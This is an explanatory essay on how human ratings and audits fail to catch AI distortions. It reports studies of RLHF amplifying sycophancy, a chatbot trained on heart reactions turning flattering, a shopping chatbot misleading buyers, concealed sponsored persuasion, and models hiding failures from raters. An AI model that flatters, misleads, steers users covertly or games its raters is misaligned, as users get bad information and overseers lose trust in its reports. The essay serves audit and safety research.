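| Reviewers who read an AI's summary | Contradictions within the summary, claims that a cited record disproves | Incidents that the summary omits or plays down |

A trial group's approval is weak evidence that a model doesn't flatter its users. Trial users seemed to like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon had to withdraw because it was too flattering.

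The reviewer is much like the shopper reading a summary of camera reviews. Suppose a safety team asks an AI to summarise 5,000 conversations, in 20 of which an assistant pushed a sponsor's product, and the summary leaves out eight of those 20. If a reviewer also reads 300 of the conversations at random, the chance of reading at least one of the missing eight is 39%. Reading about 1,500 raises the chance to 94%, but the reviewer still has to recognise the sales pitch.

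Ratings used in training need the most care because training can make a distortion more common if raters fail to notice it, whereas a lack of user complaints leaves the model unchanged.

### How training on approval rewards distortions that raters miss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training a model on people's preferences. It usually has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and people choose the one they prefer.
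2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. Developers train the first model to write answers with high scores, while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behaviour.

Accuracy affects the score only if raters notice it and prefer it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows from this. In an idealised version of the third step, the trained model gives answer y to question x with probability:

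π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(βr(x,y))

Here π₀ is the answer's probability before training, r is its score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Training makes an answer more common if its score is high compared with the alternatives.

As a hypothetical example, take a question that contains a false belief. Before training, the model agrees with the belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters who miss the error prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, because it is pleasanter to read. Raters who notice the error prefer the correction 90% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use for the second step, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The results are then as follows:

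| Raters who notice the error | Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Model agrees after light training (β = 1) | Model agrees after heavy training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 34% | 54% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 19% | 2% |

If half of the raters notice the error, heavy training nearly eliminates it. If only a tenth notice, the same training makes the error more common than the correction. The raters who notice strongly prefer the truth, but they are too few to outweigh the others' mild preference for agreement. The same would happen with an omission if the incomplete answer were a little easier to read.

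*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a related case, in which raters see only part of what an AI did. They may prefer an AI that hid a failure to one that left it visible, and so reward the deception.

Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all miss the same thing. Developers often check rating quality by measuring how much raters agree, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this can't remove a bias the raters share.

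### How much raters reward agreement in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. When the researchers selected for approval by keeping the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose and accuracy fell on those questions, while the reverse happened on the others.

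People's preference for agreement also seems to be weaker than critics of RLHF often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. They used an AI grader, which matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, to measure how far each answer validated the user. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

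| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on those cases could still learn to reward agreement in general.

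The preferences in the last column differ between groups of raters. In Chatbot Arena, people rate answers to their own questions, and they strongly favoured validation even when their claim was wrong. Community Alignment, which aimed to capture diverse values, used annotators in five countries, and they slightly preferred answers that challenged such claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. The figures for invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, but the collections differ in too many other ways to test it. If it is right, training on thumbs-up ratings from chatbots would tend to produce more sycophancy, since the people who give them are nearly always rating answers to their own questions.

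*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on such reactions. Users gave a heart emoji to about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without them. Its tone became more "bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

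When training put too much weight on users' heart reactions, the model learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The change was obvious, but judged by the number of hearts, it would have looked like an improvement. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, since users rarely give them hearts. Han and colleagues found that the reward model's scores closely tracked the number of hearts that ten earlier versions of the chatbot had received (a correlation of 0.95). A developer can therefore predict approval well and still not know whether the answers are accurate.

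In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make human evaluators more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models had scored answers about a story without being given the story. When they fixed this and other problems in one of the experiments, training made the model more accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

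### Rating an answer after its consequences are known

One way to improve ratings is to collect them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot using ratings from customers simulated by an AI model. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had found out whether the product met their needs.

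The team then tested both versions on 200 people, who had to buy an item with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Right after the conversation, people rated the first and second versions almost equally (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). After buyers learned whether their purchase had the required feature, the first version's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64% with the first version and 23% with the second.

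Participants' immediate ratings did not show which chatbot was misleading them, but their later ratings did, because the outcome had exposed the false claims. However, participants learned only whether the product had the required feature, so a chatbot that steered them towards an adequate but overpriced television could still have gone unnoticed. Someone who reads a slanted summary of a political dispute may never see an outcome that makes the slant obvious.

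Shapira and colleagues propose changing the score instead, by subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. But developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and someone would have to decide which user beliefs are false, so the method can't correct an error that nobody involved in the training has recognised.

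### Pooling weak reports from many users

Reports that are too unreliable to trust individually can still reveal a difference between two large groups. In the experiment on sponsored books by Salvi and colleagues, 14.6% of people reported bias when the chatbot concealed its persuasion, compared with 10.7% when it only placed sponsored books first. The number of users needed in each group to tell two such rates apart is approximately:

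n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of reported bias, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (two-sided), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 14.6% and 10.7%, n is about 1,140 users per group. For the openly persuasive chatbot, which 22.3% of people called biased, n is about 160.

This calculation assumes that the groups are random and equal in size, that everyone answers the same question once and independently, and that the true rates equal the observed ones, 14.6% and 10.7%. The last assumption is shaky because each group had only about 400 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 8.5 points. If the true gap were two points, an auditor would need about 4,000 users per group.

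A large company could easily survey that many people. But the number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so steering that occurs in only some conversations is much harder to detect. If the chatbot steered only one user in ten, the gap would shrink from 3.9 points to 0.39, and each group would need about 100,000 users.

Interpreting user reports requires a comparison group. A company that knew only that 14.6% of its users had reported bias could not tell whether anything was wrong, because 15% of people also reported bias in Fisher and colleagues' neutral political chatbot.

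Even a comparison group can't reveal a bias that affects both groups. Suppose both versions of an assistant favour the developer's own products, and this raises each rate by five percentage points, to 19.6% and 15.7%. The gap is still 3.9 points. If the shared bias is the only bias, the expected gap is zero, however many users are compared. Companies often test a new version against the current one, which can show whether the new version is worse but not whether both are biased.

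An auditor could avoid this problem by giving the comparison group the original sources or an assistant from another company. The sources are the safer choice, because assistants from different companies may have the same slant.

### Simulated readers in place of human ones

Surveys of this size would be much cheaper if AI models could answer in place of users. Feroz and Kunst (2026) provide a useful test of this in *Can AI Debias the News?*, although their main aim was to make news more acceptable across the political divide. They took ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and had an AI model replace emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism" and "license" with "permission".

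The researchers showed 176 Republicans a random mix of original and edited headlines. They also had AI models answer as 176 simulated readers, each with the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real participant.

The simulated readers rated the edited headlines as less biased against conservatives, by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 6. For the real readers, the difference was only 0.09 points and not statistically significant. Five other models also reacted more strongly than people did.

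Real readers could see the change when they compared the texts. When another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the edited headlines as slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 on a scale from 0 to 100). The edits had no measurable effect on people who saw only one version of each headline, as most users of an AI intermediary do.

In a second experiment, the AI reworded whole headlines. One about a "license to discriminate", for example, now attributed that view of the change to critics. Real conservatives did respond this time, rating the new versions 0.34 points less biased, but simulated conservatives responded almost three times as strongly (0.96 points). In simulations with three of the six models, liberals reacted against the new wording, which real liberals did not do. With all six models, simulated people who identified strongly with their political side responded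 more, but this was not true of the real participants.

These results suggest that models can help auditors find differences in wording but should not replace users in tests of whether people would notice them. A developer who tested a slanted assistant on simulated users could conclude that people would notice the slant when most of them wouldn't. This error is dangerous because it makes users look better protected than they are. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments reduced a slant instead of adding one and asked people to rate bias instead of spotting edits.

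### Checks that don't depend on users noticing

Auditors can learn more by giving people both the AI's output and its source, as the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union did when journalists reviewed answers about the news. To catch omissions, reviewers should probably read the source first and note what matters in it, so that the summary doesn't influence their view of what is important.

Test items with known answers can check the AI, not only its reviewers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages for this purpose, each containing a claim they had labelled in advance as deserving agreement or not.

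Their results also show that tests need to resemble ordinary use. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement was about seven percentage points more common when a profile of the user came just before the message. Many assistants now store such information, so an auditor who tests with a new account may see less sycophancy than regular users do.

It also helps to measure what people believe or choose, in addition to how they rate the AI. The table applies the earlier formula to three measures from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, comparing the chatbot that concealed its persuasion with the one that only placed sponsored books first:

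| What the auditor compares | Concealed persuasion | Placement only | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who report bias | 14.6% | 10.7% | About 1,140 |
| Share of the books they name that are sponsored | 68.0% | 37.6% | Under 400 |
| Share of users who choose a sponsored book | 40.7% | 26.8% | About 180 |

The middle figure is rough because it assumes that everyone who reported bias named one book. Even so, detecting this steering takes far fewer users when the evidence is their choices rather than their reports of bias. For an openly persuasive chatbot, the choices of about 30 users per group would be enough.

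Auditors can make the last two comparisons only if they know which books are sponsored. This is a strong argument for making companies tell auditors what they have told an assistant to promote. Telling users is less effective, as the "Sponsored" labels showed. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of an assistant's hidden instructions, and rules that separate its recommendations from the company's commercial aims. Disclosure would not reveal a slant that the company doesn't know about, so auditors would still need to test the assistant's behaviour.

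### Cost, paternalism and auditors who use AI themselves

Careful human review need not be too expensive for systems that hold millions of conversations a day, because the sample needed to estimate how common a distortion is depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the total number of conversations. If about 20% of answers are distorted, reviewing some 700 random answers gives an estimate within three percentage points, whether the company has a hundred thousand users or a hundred million. Companies have a stronger case for objecting to the expense when distortions are rare. A reviewer would have to read nearly 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a distortion that occurs in 1 in 1,300. It makes sense to use complaints and automated filters to decide where to look for rare distortions, and a smaller random sample to find out what the filters miss.

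The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, but users' own later judgements offer a reply. Many people like an agreeable assistant, so an auditor who overrules their ratings seems to be telling them what they should want. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, however, the people who had approved of the misleading chatbot marked it down once they knew the result. Taking that later judgement seriously respects their wishes at least as much as relying on the first.

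This reply works when a television lacks a promised feature, but it doesn't settle how much comfort an assistant should offer after a quarrel, or which framing of a strike is fair. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating agreement with a genuine preference as appropriate. Auditors' findings would be easiest to defend if they concentrated on false claims, omissions the user would want to know about, and aims the company has concealed. They could leave users free to choose a supportive tone.

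Auditors also increasingly need AI to read material on this scale, and their tools can have the same faults as the systems they check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this by selecting values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and then training a small model on the judge's scores. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The result shows that the problem can occur but does not establish how often, because the researchers deliberately looked for values with this effect.

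Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The six models that Feroz and Kunst used to simulate readers all came from OpenAI, and all overestimated how much people would respond to milder words. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress with another approach, which trains models through debate when AI supplies the feedback. But auditors still need people to check some cases against the original without an AI's help. Otherwise, they can't tell whether their AI judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.
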